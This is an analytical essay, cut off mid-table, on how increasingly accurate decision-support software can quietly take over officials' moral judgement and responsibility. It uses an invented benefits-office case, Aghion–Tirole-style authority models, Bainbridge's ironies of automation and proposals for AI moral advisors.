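# How improving AI can replace human moral judgement and responsibility unnoticed, and how to detect it

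## What it means for a decision aid to replace moral judgement

A decision aid is software that scores, ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. Doctors use it to read scans, police forces to forecast crime, and welfare offices to review claims. The person stays involved to catch mistakes, and because many of these decisions are moral. People gain or lose by them, and someone should be able to answer for them. As the software improves, the person finds fewer reasons to disagree with it. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have asked whether the software can then take over the judgement without anyone having decided that it should, and how anyone would find out.

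A benefits officer must decide whether to cut a family's housing support. The office and its rules are invented, but *Humans and Machines* (2023), an opinion from the German Ethics Council, the independent body that advises Germany's parliament and government, reports that public authorities already use decision software to review and allocate social services. In this office, the officer may cut support if a household failed to report a rise in income above a set limit, unless it had good reason. A mother of two took on evening shifts in March and reported them in July. In between, she was nursing her father. The software reads the payslips and correspondence and recommends a cut.

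When the program was new to the office, it sometimes counted a payslip twice or missed a letter, and the officer found a mistake most days. Over three years the supplier removed these faults. The current version also reads claimants' letters and drafts a paragraph of reasons. The rule in the office manual that the officer decides has not changed in that time.

Very little may have changed. The officer may still open every file, think about the father, and agree with most recommendations because most of them are right. Or she may glance at the screen and sign. The family gets the same letter either way, and she may accept the same share of recommendations, but if she only glances and signs, she has stopped judging the case herself.

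### The abilities she may have stopped using

Moral competence is the ability to see what matters morally in a case, weigh conflicting values, give reasons and act on them. The German Ethics Council uses the older term "practical reason" and divides it into eight components, which fit the officer's work closely.

| Component | In the housing case |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding moral vocabulary | Knowing what "good reason" and "hardship" cover |
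| Drawing distinctions and feeling empathy | Telling an overwhelmed parent from a dishonest one |
| Weighing conflicting aspects and values | Setting the children's home against fairness to claimants who did report on time |
| A reflective approach to rules | Asking whether the reporting rule was meant for a case like this |
| Grasping complex circumstances intuitively | Sensing on the telephone that there is more to the story |
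| Discernment | Picking out which facts in a thick file should count |
| Justifying judgements and actions | Giving the mother reasons that she could dispute |
| Controlling affect and impulse | Acting on the conclusion despite a long queue or an irritating letter |

The Council holds that these abilities depend on one another, and the example supports this. An officer who never speaks to the mother has less to feel empathy about, and so less to weigh in the decision.

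The Council said in 2023 that software has neither theoretical nor practical reason, although it acknowledged a fierce debate about whether machines could simulate these abilities. That position looks less secure now. In the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a moral and political philosopher calls leading models "preternaturally capable at normative reasoning of a certain kind", pointing to how well they sort acceptable requests from dangerous ones for millions of users. So it would be unwise to rest the case for the officer on the claim that a program cannot reason about morals. Whether the program has replaced her judgement depends on whether she used her own abilities on this family's case, however capable the program is.

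### When the officer is responsible

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew what she was doing. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) traces both conditions to Aristotle, who required that the action originate in the agent and that the agent not be ignorant of what she was doing. When harm occurs and nobody meets both conditions, the situation is called a responsibility gap.

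Control seems easy to establish here, since the officer could reject any recommendation with one click. Knowledge is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things of which a person plausibly has to be aware:

- the action itself, under a fitting description ("I am cutting this family's support", as opposed to "I am clearing the queue")
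- its moral significance
- its consequences
- the alternatives open to her

Philosophers dispute the details. Some require the officer to foresee that this family might lose its flat, while others require only that she foresee harm to someone. Some drop the requirement about alternatives. But an officer who signs without opening the file would have trouble meeting nearly any version of the requirements, because she may not know about the sick father.

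Most philosophers accept that a person can be to blame for not knowing something, as when she skipped a manual she ought to have read. One group, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls volitionists, holds that she is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from an earlier act, such as throwing the manual away, that she knew was wrong and knew would leave her ignorant. If the officer in the benefits office opened slightly fewer files each month and never chose to stop, there may be no such act, and she oddly escapes blame because the habit formed without her noticing. Opponents reply that a belief at the back of the mind can be awareness enough, since otherwise people could avoid blame simply by not thinking about what they do. The opponents' view is more convincing if the officer had some inkling of what she was doing, but the dispute remains unsettled if she had none.

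Responsibility also includes answering to the family. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that philosophers generally distinguish three aspects of responsibility: authorship of an action with liability for it, a duty of care for some task, and an obligation to justify what one does with good reasons. Coeckelbergh emphasises the last, arguing that people affected by a decision may demand reasons from whoever made it. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues similarly, from the knowledge condition, that a person who bases a decision on a system's recommendation needs an explanation of that recommendation to be responsible for the decision. The paragraph drafted by the newest version of the officer's software may supply that explanation, but it may also let her send the mother a well-written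 justification without having thought about the case herself.

### Questions with an answer and questions without one

The supplier can show that the program has improved. In the first year it got a household's income wrong in, say, one case out of twelve, and now it does so in one out of four hundred. These error rates measure functional performance, which is how well a system does on a measured task. Measuring it requires an answer to compare with, and some questions in the family's case have one, such as whether the household's income passed the limit in March and whether the office received a notice before July. Anyone with the payslips and the post log can check.

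Two experienced officers, however, could read the same file and disagree about whether nursing her father gave the mother good reason for her silence, and neither would have made a mistake. This is a judgement call, a choice between defensible options that depends on values or assumptions and has no answer to check against. The term is common in expert work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes choices in data analysis that have several reasonable answers and depend on the experience and values of the person making them.

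The distinction matters for research as well as for the officer. Most studies of people working with decision aids ask whether people rely on the software too much or too little. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, points out that those terms presuppose a correct answer, because relying too much means accepting a wrong recommendation. Nobody can count the wrong recommendations on judgement calls, so a person could hand every such call to the software without over-relying on it by the usual definition.

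In practice the two kinds of question come together. The officer's screen shows only the word "cut", which depends on a sum she could check and also on a view of what counts as a good reason, which she had no way to check. Three years of correct sums are evidence that the sums are reliable, but not that the excuse was judged correctly.

Questions that look purely factual can also involve value choices. The German Ethics Council observes that reducing one source of error in a statistical system can increase another, so deciding which errors matter most is partly an ethical matter. A program tuned to catch all unreported income will flag more families who did nothing wrong. The Council gives the real example of AMAS, an Austrian system that predicts jobseekers' prospects of finding work. Critics faulted it for putting the aims of a restrictive fiscal policy ahead of individual need.

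An office might try to get round the problem by scoring the program against the office's past decisions. If experienced officers accepted "caring for a parent" as a good reason in nine cases out of ten, a program that does the same scores well. *Discerning What Matters (2025)*, a study of moral competence in language models, warns against reading too much into such a score, because a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their errors and still might not be competent at mathematics. The study also points out that tests usually give the model a scenario in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts, though selecting those facts is a large part of moral judgement. In casework, a benefits form with no field for a sick relative leaves that fact out before the program runs.

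Good performance is still evidence that a model will keep performing well, but it is weaker evidence than proof of moral competence, especially for cases unlike those the model has already handled. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham reports on a paper in *Nature* by the university's May and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They argue that current tests do not prove moral competence in AI models, and that such proof would probably be the best evidence that a model will go on performing well at scale, for instance in allocating organ transplants.

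### Assistance, substitution and authority

A decision aid assists a person's judgement if it informs that judgement, and replaces it if the aid settles the outcome whether or not the person judges. The same program can do either. Suppose it adds up someone's payslips and an officer then considers that person's excuse. The program has replaced the officer's arithmetic, which hardly anyone will regret, and assisted her judgement. If she signs without reading, it has replaced her judgement as well.

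Judging and deferring are harder to tell apart when she reads the drafted reasons before the file and finds them convincing. She is still judging, with help, if she tests those reasons against what the mother wrote, but she is deferring if she adopts them because the system produced them, and she may not be able to tell which she did.

Economists have a vocabulary for the gap between the office manual and the officer's desk. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Their model has a superior, who holds the formal right, and a subordinate, who investigates possible projects and proposes one. The superior can always overrule him. She does so when she has informed herself and prefers something else. When she has not, she approves his proposal, for fear of picking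 something worse. Her expected payoff is

u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where E is the probability that she learns enough to choose for herself, e is the probability that the subordinate does, and B is what her preferred project is worth to her. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far his preferred project also serves her ends, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e.

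In this example, which uses invented numbers, the officer is the superior and the software is the subordinate. The software has real authority over files that it properly assesses and she has not mastered. In the first year, she masters 90% of files and the software properly assesses 60%, so it has real authority in 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%, of cases. In the third year, she masters 20% and the software properly assesses 95%, so its share rises to 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, although her formal right to decide is unchanged.

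Aghion and Tirole also name conditions that shift real authority from superiors to subordinates, and several would be familiar in a benefits office. An overloaded superior has little time to inform herself about each proposal and ends up endorsing many poor ones. Urgency has a similar effect. They mention outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the document is finished, when they can do little except accept it. A benefits officer is in much the same position if she first sees a case when the recommendation is already on her screen and she has a deadline to meet.

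Their model describes people, so it fits a program imperfectly. Unlike a program, the subordinate has a career to think of and works harder when he expects to get his way. The program's priorities come from whoever specified, trained and configured it, and they may differ from the officer's, which is what α captures. More importantly, the superior in the model yields because the subordinate knows more. That is a good reason for the officer to accept the program's sum, but knowing more about the payslips doesn't help to judge the excuse. Whether she should accept the program's judgement of the excuse depends almost entirely on α, meaning whether the program weighs family duty against prompt reporting roughly as she would. She can find that out only by judging some cases herself.

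### Three senses of "without notice"

The superior in the economists' model knows that she is rubber-stamping, but the officer may not realise that she is doing so herself, and her employer may not realise it either. A transfer of judgement can go unnoticed in three senses, which need not occur together.

A decision aid may replace moral judgement without anyone having decided that it should. An authority that openly automates a procedure has to take steps such as issuing a tender, amending a regulation or defending the change. The benefits office took no such steps, and there is no date on which the software took over the decisions. The German Ethics Council allows for the possibility that a support system gradually takes over decisions without anyone intending it.

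A person may not notice that a decision aid has replaced their judgement. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, analysts worked with an AI agent that was randomly set to favour one of two defensible options. They followed the agent's bias on 86% of the analytical decisions, yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The records may not show whether an official exercised judgement. The case system stores a recommendation, an outcome and the name of the official who confirmed it, and these entries are the same whether the official was careful or careless. Written reasons may not show it either, since only 15% of the analysts in the trial mentioned the agent when they justified their choices.

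People can fail to notice that a decision aid has replaced judgement even when someone else knows it or a log shows it. An officer with forty files to clear in a day may know that she is signing them unread, while the records show forty decisions by a named official. A colleague may feel sure that she weighed every case, although the access log shows that she never opened the letters. Or a manager may have set the target at forty knowing that nobody could read so many. In that case the manager did decide to hand the judgement to the aid, but the mother with the signed letter still has no way to find out.

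## The case that improvement itself moves judgement away from people

The benefits officer stopped judging without deciding to and without her employer asking her to. Several writers since the 1970s have argued that this can happen because a program that keeps improving gives people less and less reason to judge for themselves. On this view, the improvement itself causes the loss of judgement, so fixing the program's remaining faults could make that loss worse.

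Psychologists first described the problem in industrial plants and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both tasks get harder as the system improves, because the operator sees few failures and gets little practice, and the failures that do occur tend to be unusual. Bainbridge found it ironic that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may be.

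Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with machines, later turned this into a general rule she called the automation conundrum. She wrote in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that the more automation a system has and the more reliable it becomes, the less its overseers know about what is going on and the less able they are to take over. She extended the rule to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). Some of the shortcomings she attributed to ChatGPT that year have since become much less marked, but if she is right, the conundrum gets worse as they disappear.

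The German Ethics Council applied a similar idea to decisions about people. It warned that a system could gradually take over these decisions even where rules limit it to supporting them. It attributed the danger to automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other evidence, even when the recommendation is wrong.

The engineers' argument may not apply to a benefits office, because watching a chemical process is quite unlike reading about a mother who nursed her father. Some steps in the argument are also stronger than others.

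### Rarer errors, fewer checks

In the first year, the program got a household's income wrong in one case out of twelve. An officer who handled ten files a day would have found a mistake nearly every day, which would have given her a reason to keep checking. At one error in four hundred, she would have to check every file for eight weeks to find one.

People are bad at this kind of search. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happened there. She concluded that nobody can do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. The half-hour limit probably doesn't apply directly to the officer, who opens a new file each time and can pause when she likes.

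Trust seems a more likely cause in her case. According to the Council, people often trust algorithms' results more readily than other people's, and so, at least unconsciously, they hand over responsibility to the system as if it were an actor. Psychologists have tested such claims in experiments.

She might also stop checking on purpose. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, noted that people who oversee automation can lose track of what it is doing, intentionally or unintentionally. The officer may decide that the files are no longer worth reading and that she would do more good by phoning claimants. Or she may mean to read them but only skim them, without noticing until the end of the afternoon. The deliberate choice is easier to analyse, and a simple model shows how it can go wrong even if she reasons well.

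### When checking stops paying

Suppose that the officer checks a recommendation only when she expects the check to be worth more than it costs. That is the case when

(1 − a) × d × L > c

where a is the program's accuracy, d is the chance that she spots an error if she checks, L is the loss that a wrong decision causes, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, times the chance that she notices, times what she saves by noticing.

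Suppose a wrong decision costs €2,000, the reviewer spots six in ten errors, and each check takes €40 of her time. She then stops checking once the AI's accuracy exceeds 96.7%.

| Program's accuracy | Expected gain from a check | Does she check, at €40? | Decisions that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €120 | Yes | 4% |
| 95% | €60 | Yes | 2% |
| 97% | €36 | No | 3% |
| 99% | €12 | No | 1% |

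At 95% accuracy, one recommendation in twenty is wrong and she catches 60% of those, so 2% of decisions are wrong. At 97%, she has stopped checking, so all the program's errors go through and 3% of decisions are wrong. When she stops, the share of wrong decisions jumps from 1.3% to 3.3%. The program would have to reach 98.7% accuracy on its own before families were as safe from mistakes as they were just before she stopped.

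The danger therefore lies in the middle range between a poor program, whose errors the officer catches often enough to stay alert, and a nearly perfect one, which leaves her few errors to catch. An office that bought a poor program could enter this range as the program improved, without making any new decision about how much to rely on it.

The most important assumption behind these results is that she never overturns a correct recommendation. If she overturned one correct recommendation in a hundred, 2.95% of decisions would be wrong when the program is 95% accurate, barely fewer than the 3% that would be wrong with an unchecked program at 97%. She would also stop checking earlier, when the program reached about 95.1% accuracy. Applying the model to a real office therefore requires finding out how often checkers overturn correct recommendations, as well as how often they correct wrong ones.

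The model also assumes that all errors are equally serious and equally easy to spot. In practice, the supplier probably fixes the obvious ones first, such as the payslip counted twice, and leaves the subtle ones. Her chance of spotting an error would then fall as accuracy rose, and she would stop checking sooner. But she need not check all files or none. If she could tell which were risky, she could check only those, which would reduce the jump in wrong decisions.

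Finally, the calculation assumes that she counts the full €2,000 loss from a wrong decision. Most of that loss falls on the family, and she may hear of it only if they appeal. If she counts only a quarter of it, she treats a wrong decision as a €500 loss and stops checking once accuracy exceeds 86.7%. At 90% accuracy, a €40 check would prevent €120 of expected loss, but she counts only €30 of that and skips the check. One decision in ten is then wrong instead of one in twenty-five. Between 86.7% and 96.7% accuracy, she skips checks that would save more than they cost for everyone combined.

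### Loss of practice

So far her skill has stayed constant, but Bainbridge thought it would decline. Bainbridge reported that experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Such skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". She argued that knowledge also depends on use, because people retrieve what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practice.

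The benefits officer's equivalent skill is recognising a good excuse. She developed it by listening to claimants, deciding for herself and sometimes learning later that she had been wrong. If she stops doing these things, she may lose some of that skill, which is known as moral deskilling. However, Bainbridge's evidence comes from plant control and doesn't establish that moral judgement fades in the same way. An officer also weighs excuses at home, among friends and in the rest of her work, whereas plant operators have few chances to practise their skills away from the plant.

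If disuse does halve the officer's chance of spotting an error, from 0.6 to 0.3, she stops checking once the program is more than 93.3% accurate, instead of 96.7%. Suppose a change in the benefit rules then lowers the program's accuracy from 97% to 94%. An officer in practice would expect a €40 check to save €72, so she would start checking again, leaving 2.4% of decisions wrong. An officer out of practice would expect the check to save only €36, so she wouldn't start again, leaving 6% wrong. The program did far less harm when it first reached 94% accuracy, because the officer was still good at catching its mistakes.

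Even this assumes that she knows accuracy has fallen. Checking the program was her main way of learning how accurate it was, and she has stopped. Unless someone else tells her, she will go on treating it as 97% accurate, and she may not feel that she is missing anything. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between how well people thought they understood a situation and how well they did by objective measures. Endsley also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the car's Autopilot made them more aware, and 45% reported that they had become more complacent.

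New staff may never acquire the skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An officer who joins the benefits office in its fourth year has never decided a case there without a recommendation in front of her. The Council feared a similar loss among doctors and recommended targeted training to counteract it. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice on the job. A finance department would also find it hardest to see why these systems need that spending.

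### Less time, and reasons only for disagreement

The employer also responds to the improvement. A manager who sees that officers accept nearly every recommendation may conclude that they can handle more files. If the target rises to forty a day, even a quick twenty-minute reading of each file would take more than thirteen hours. The higher target makes each check more expensive, because an officer who reads one file properly falls behind on others. If the cost of a check doubled to €80, even an officer who had her full skill and felt the whole loss from a mistake would stop checking once the AI's accuracy rose above 93.3%.

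Many managers would also ask an officer to give a written reason when she departs from a program that is usually right. Agreeing then takes one click, while disagreeing takes a paragraph that her supervisor will read. Suppose that the paragraph costs her €100 in time and awkwardness, and that she feels only €500 of the loss from a wrong decision. Each error she catches is then worth €400 to her, so she stops checking once the program is more than 83.3% accurate, instead of 86.7%. She may also notice that she alone is to blame if she wrongly overrides the program, but shares the blame if she wrongly follows it.

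Asking officers to record every case would not necessarily help. Bainbridge writes that plant managers traditionally made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Officers could similarly tick a box marked "I have reviewed this file" without taking in what the file says.

The Council describes how new technology, once it is routine, can create dependence and pressure to adapt, and can close off options people had before. A benefits office that has cut its staff to match the faster pace would have to hire before it could return to reading every file. But this step in the argument depends more on ordinary management incentives than on anything about AI, and those incentives are easier to counter than the limits of human attention. A court, or an agency with a firm rule on caseloads, could buy the same program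 and keep the time per case unchanged.

### Questions without an error rate

The benefits office first used its program to add up payslips and eventually used it to draft reasons for decisions. Each extension looked safe because the previous one had worked. In Endsley's conundrum, "more automation" includes automating more functions and longer sequences of tasks, and an office that trusts its program is likely to want both.

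The checking model doesn't cover the later extensions, because its first term is the program's accuracy. The 97% applies only to the program's sums, and a judgement call such as the mother's excuse has no accuracy to put in.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to such extensions on other grounds. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. A decade later, in the preface to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, partly reprinted in the magazine *Computers and People* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them". *The Limits of Computation*, an article about Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes his view that computers might reach "correct" judicial and psychiatric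 decisions in some cases, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Greater accuracy therefore doesn't answer Weizenbaum's objection. He compared such machines to very sophisticated coin-flippers. A judge who tossed a coin and happened to convict the guilty man would still have wronged him, and a better record would only make the coin more tempting to use. But Weizenbaum also claimed that the basis must *always* be unacceptable, which he didn't show. A current program that reads the mother's letter and weighs her duty to her father against the reporting rule, in words she could dispute, is harder to compare to a coin than anything he could have seen in 1976.

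His claim that people had begun to remake the world in the image of the computer long before there were any computers has held up better. When a benefits office has reduced hardship to four tick-boxes, the officer is already following a calculation, and software introduced later only does it faster.

Judgement can also move because of how engineers connect programs to one another. Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020), in *Moral control and ownership in AI systems*, warned that AI may replace human conscience "in large chunks of life". They wrote that designers can leave moral control in human hands, obstruct or diminish it, or prevent it altogether. They pointed out that AI systems are often networks of machines that pass information and decisions to each other and to people. They argued that moral agency remains only if someone can trace the input, process and output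 at each point.

Suppose the tax authority's fraud program gives the mother a high risk score, and the benefits program uses that score. Whoever built the fraud program decided what counts as suspicious, but the recommendation on the officer's screen does not show that decision. The officer could read the whole file, think hard about the father and still not be the one who settled the matter. More diligence would not help, because her habits did not cause the problem.

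### Why nobody notices

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault in an industrial plant by compensating for it until the operator can no longer recover the process, and she concluded that automatic systems should "fail obviously". Even a hidden fault usually ends in a shutdown, a spoiled batch or worse, whereas a wrongly cut benefit produces a letter that looks like the others. If the mother does not appeal, the case closes and the office learns nothing from it.

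The figures an office is likely to record could improve while wrong decisions become more common. In the checking model, the program's accuracy rises from 95% to 97% and the time per case falls, but the share of wrong decisions rises by half. To detect this, someone would have to take a sample of finished cases and decide them again independently.

Nothing changes on paper either, since the officer keeps her formal right to decide. The Council distinguishes the intentional replacement of people by technology from changes in behaviour that can narrow what people do and decide "insidiously and in part unconsciously", without anyone involved intending it. It wants the transfer of human activity to AI to be transparent to everyone affected, including the claimants. An office could comply by telling claimants on the day it automated a procedure, but it is much less clear when it should tell them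 that its officers had gradually come to sign decisions without making them.

In 1972 Weizenbaum worried, in a passage that *The Limits of Computation* also quotes, that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", and that people would then have no basis for challenging it. The mother's position is slightly different, because she has a named officer to challenge and a manual which states that the officer decides. If the officer has stopped deciding, the name at the foot of the letter makes that harder to suspect.

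### Why an employer might prefer a weaker program

If better software makes people less careful, an employer might do better with worse software. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when this is true. They adapted Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a superior can overrule a subordinate but often approves his proposals. In their version, an AI investigates for the superior at no extra cost.

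In the benefits office, the employer is the superior and the officer the subordinate. The AI finds the employer's best option with probability E. The officer can inform herself as well, with probability e, but doing so takes effort. If she has the final say, she chooses what she prefers when she is informed and follows the AI when she is not. The employer's payoff is then

u = e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B

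where B is the value of the best option to the employer and α is the share of that value which the officer's own choice would deliver. The officer sets her effort knowing how good the AI is. The better it is, the less she loses by being uninformed, and the less effort she makes. Her effort falls further if the AI's choices suit her.

A special case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the cost of effort is quadratic, as in one of the paper's examples, and the officer is just as happy with the AI's choice as with her own. Her probability of informing herself is then 1 − E. If her own choice is worth 80% of the best option, the employer gets 80% of the maximum with no AI. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the employer gets 65%, because the officer informs herself less often and the AI doesn't make up the difference. The employer gets back to 80% only when the AI succeeds 80% of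 the time, and gets 89% when it succeeds 90% of the time.

This special case exaggerates the danger because it assumes that an officer without an AI always informs herself, which no real officer does. In the general model, the employer always gains from a better AI if the officer's aims differ enough from the employer's, or if her effort responds little to the AI's quality. Otherwise the employer may choose an AI less reliable than the best available. If a perfect AI existed, the employer would give it the decision, so the case for choosing a weaker one applies only when the available AIs are imperfect.

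Athey and colleagues also consider an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the employee dislikes so much that she works to avoid them. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives an example from hiring. Managers who favour applicants like themselves might read every application to find arguments for their own candidates if an unbiased AI kept recommending other people. Greater effort improves a decision only if the person is trying to do the right thing, and these managers would be making the effort in order to discriminate.

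In the checking model, too, a less accurate program can reduce errors. If the office replaced its 97% program with a 95% one and the officer resumed checking, wrong decisions would fall from 3% to 2%, at a cost of €40 of her time per case. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. She cited a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. An office would also have trouble explaining to a family that it had deliberately kept a faulty program and that the officer had missed the mistake in their case.

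### Is it simply rational to check less?

Few people check a pocket calculator's answers, and nobody thinks them careless. An economist could defend the officer in the same way, using the model's own figures. At 95% accuracy with checking, each case costs €80 on average, made up of €40 in expected losses from wrong decisions and €40 for her time. At 97%, each case costs €64 with checking and €60 without, so she is right to stop, and she can spend the time on claimants who need it. If she wrongly overturns one correct recommendation in a hundred, checking even does harm above about 98.4% accuracy, because she introduces more errors than she removes.

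This defence is largely convincing for the payslips but weaker for the family, because the office does not share its savings with them. When the program's accuracy rises from 95% to 97% and checking stops, the office saves €40 a case in time, while the expected loss from wrong decisions rises from €40 to €60. The total cost falls, but the extra €20 loss falls mostly on claimants, who had no say in the change.

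Her calculation also leaves out possible future falls in accuracy. At 97% accuracy, checking costs €4 a case more than not checking. If accuracy later falls to 94%, an officer who has kept in practice and notices the fall cuts the average cost by €32, from €120 to €88. On these figures, continuing to check would pay for itself if more than one case in nine arose in such a bad period. If checking one file in ten were enough to keep her skill, that threshold would drop to about one case in eighty. An officer whose manager counts today's files has no reason to keep checking, but her employer has a reason to want it, provided that it knows the skill is disappearing.

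The comparison with a calculator fails completely for the mother's excuse, which has no error rate. The officer read that part of the file partly to find mistakes, but her reading was also how a person came to consider what the mother had to say. A rational officer could stop checking the sums but keep reading the letters and making up her own mind about excuses. Bainbridge, Endsley and the Council give reasons to doubt that habits are so selective, especially when the sum and the excuse reach her as a single word on a screen. If officers can keep the two apart, better arithmetic does not threaten their judgement and may leave them more time for it.

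## The case that the better performer should decide, and what may be lost

The program may be better than the benefits officer at judging claimants' excuses, as well as at doing the sums. If it weighed family duty against prompt reporting more fairly than she does, leaving the excuses to her would mean treating claimants less fairly so that she could go on judging, which seems hard to justify.

The mother needs her flat and has a claim to the best decision the office can give her. She has no stake in how the office keeps its staff in practice. Suppose the office decides 10,000 cases a year, the officers get 4% of the checkable questions wrong, and the program alone would get 2% wrong. If the officers stayed in charge, 200 more families a year would get a wrong decision. A surgeon who refused a better instrument to develop her own skill would wrong her patient. Hospitals do let trainee surgeons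 operate, but they justify this by future patients' need for surgeons, and they put an experienced colleague beside the trainee.

The German Ethics Council took a similar position on medicine. It warned about software that gradually takes over decisions, but still recommended that all relevant patients have access to AI that has proved superior.

John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that handing some tragic choices to machines can be worthwhile because it spares people the burden of making them, even if nobody is then fully responsible for the outcome. In a tragic choice, the person deciding fails someone with a serious claim whichever option she takes, and she has to live with having chosen. An officer who has one hardship payment to give and two desperate families to consider faces such a choice. Danaher's argument doesn't depend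 on the machine choosing better than she would.

Most defenders of AI in moral decisions argue that it would choose better than people, and they can point to many human failings. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, describe people as poor processors of information, poor moral judges and poor moral agents. People lack the time to gather the facts. They violate their own principles, as when racist intuitions distort the judgements of committed egalitarians. They may also judge well but act badly because they are weak-willed or have low blood sugar. Governments do no better than individuals. In the 1990s, India and Zaire responded to bubonic plague with military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria prompted no such measures, although they caused far more illness and death.

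Inconsistent decisions are a problem even when a question has no right answer. Suppose the officer excuses a man who nursed his mother but, tired on a Friday afternoon, refuses a woman who nursed her father. Either decision might be defensible alone, but the time of day can't justify treating the two claimants differently. A program that gives similar cases similar answers would remove that injustice without anyone having to know which answer is correct.

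A consistent program might also be unfair to everyone in a certain group. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants in the United States are to reoffend. It wrongly marked black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones, and wrongly marked white defendants as safe more often than black ones. The program's owner rejects many of the criticisms, and whether the program is unfair depends largely on how one defines fairness. But consistency is only part of what would make a program the better judge.

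### An adviser that works from the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu proposed a program that would counter these failings without changing the user's values. The user would tell it what she cares about, or answer questions from which it could infer her principles. It would then gather facts she has no time to collect, compare her options with those principles, and recommend the best fit or rank several. Most of their examples are everyday choices, such as which bin an environmentalist should use for her paper cup, or which eggs someone worried about animal welfare should buy.

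They modelled it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all the facts at once, has no personal interest or passions, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth used this observer's reactions to explain what moral statements mean. The advisor differs from Firth's observer mainly in taking its moral criteria from the user, so each recommendation has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". This would settle the question about α, Aghion and Tirole's measure of how closely a subordinate's aims match his superior's, because the advisor's aims would come from the user.

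The advisor would efficiently help a user with vile principles follow them. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose that a panel of moral experts build in filters, such as ones against advice to kill or steal. They accept that this would make the advisor unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is right. They argue that users who know about this limit would be no worse off in those cases than without an advisor.

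They also don't expect users simply to obey. Someone who believes in doing the most good for the most people might learn from the advisor that she ought to give half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she doesn't hold that belief after all. She is working towards what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which her principles and her particular judgements fit together. In this example, the advice makes her think harder because it surprises her. The better an advisor learned her values, the less often it would surprise her and prompt her to think, much as the officer finds fewer reasons to check as the program's sums improve.

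The proposal also works differently in a public office. A shopper may choose her own values, but the officer spends public money under a statute, and the mother should not lose her flat because she was assigned an officer who prizes punctuality. The program's values therefore have to come from the law, the ministry or whoever configured it. The office could still gain better information and more even decisions, but it could no longer use Giubilini and Savulescu's defence of their program, that it respects and even enhances the user's moral autonomy.

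Such advisors were speculative in 2017. In *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, Berber (2025) still knew of no tool built for the purpose, although people could already ask ChatGPT for moral advice. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes such a tool, built from several language models.

### Replacing the person or improving her

Moral enhancement is any intervention that aims to improve a person's moral capacities and, through them, her motives and behaviour. Berber applies the term to AI and separates substitutive enhancement, in which the system makes the moral decision and the person carries it out, from auxiliary enhancement, in which the system helps her decide. Auxiliary systems are either value-driven or value-open. A value-driven system, such as Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, recommends whatever fits the user's values. Value-open systems make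 no recommendations, and the best-known is the "Socratic" assistant proposed by Lara and Deckers, which questions the user and points out weaknesses in her reasoning.

Berber judges each type by whether it leads to better decisions, whether the person still directs herself, and what happens to her moral skills.

| Type of system | Better decisions? | Who directs the person? | Effect on her moral skill |
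| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitutive | Yes, and quickly, if the system really is superior | The system | She has no occasion to develop it |
| Value-driven | Only if her values are good ones | She does | Uncertain: she may learn what her values imply, or stop reasoning |
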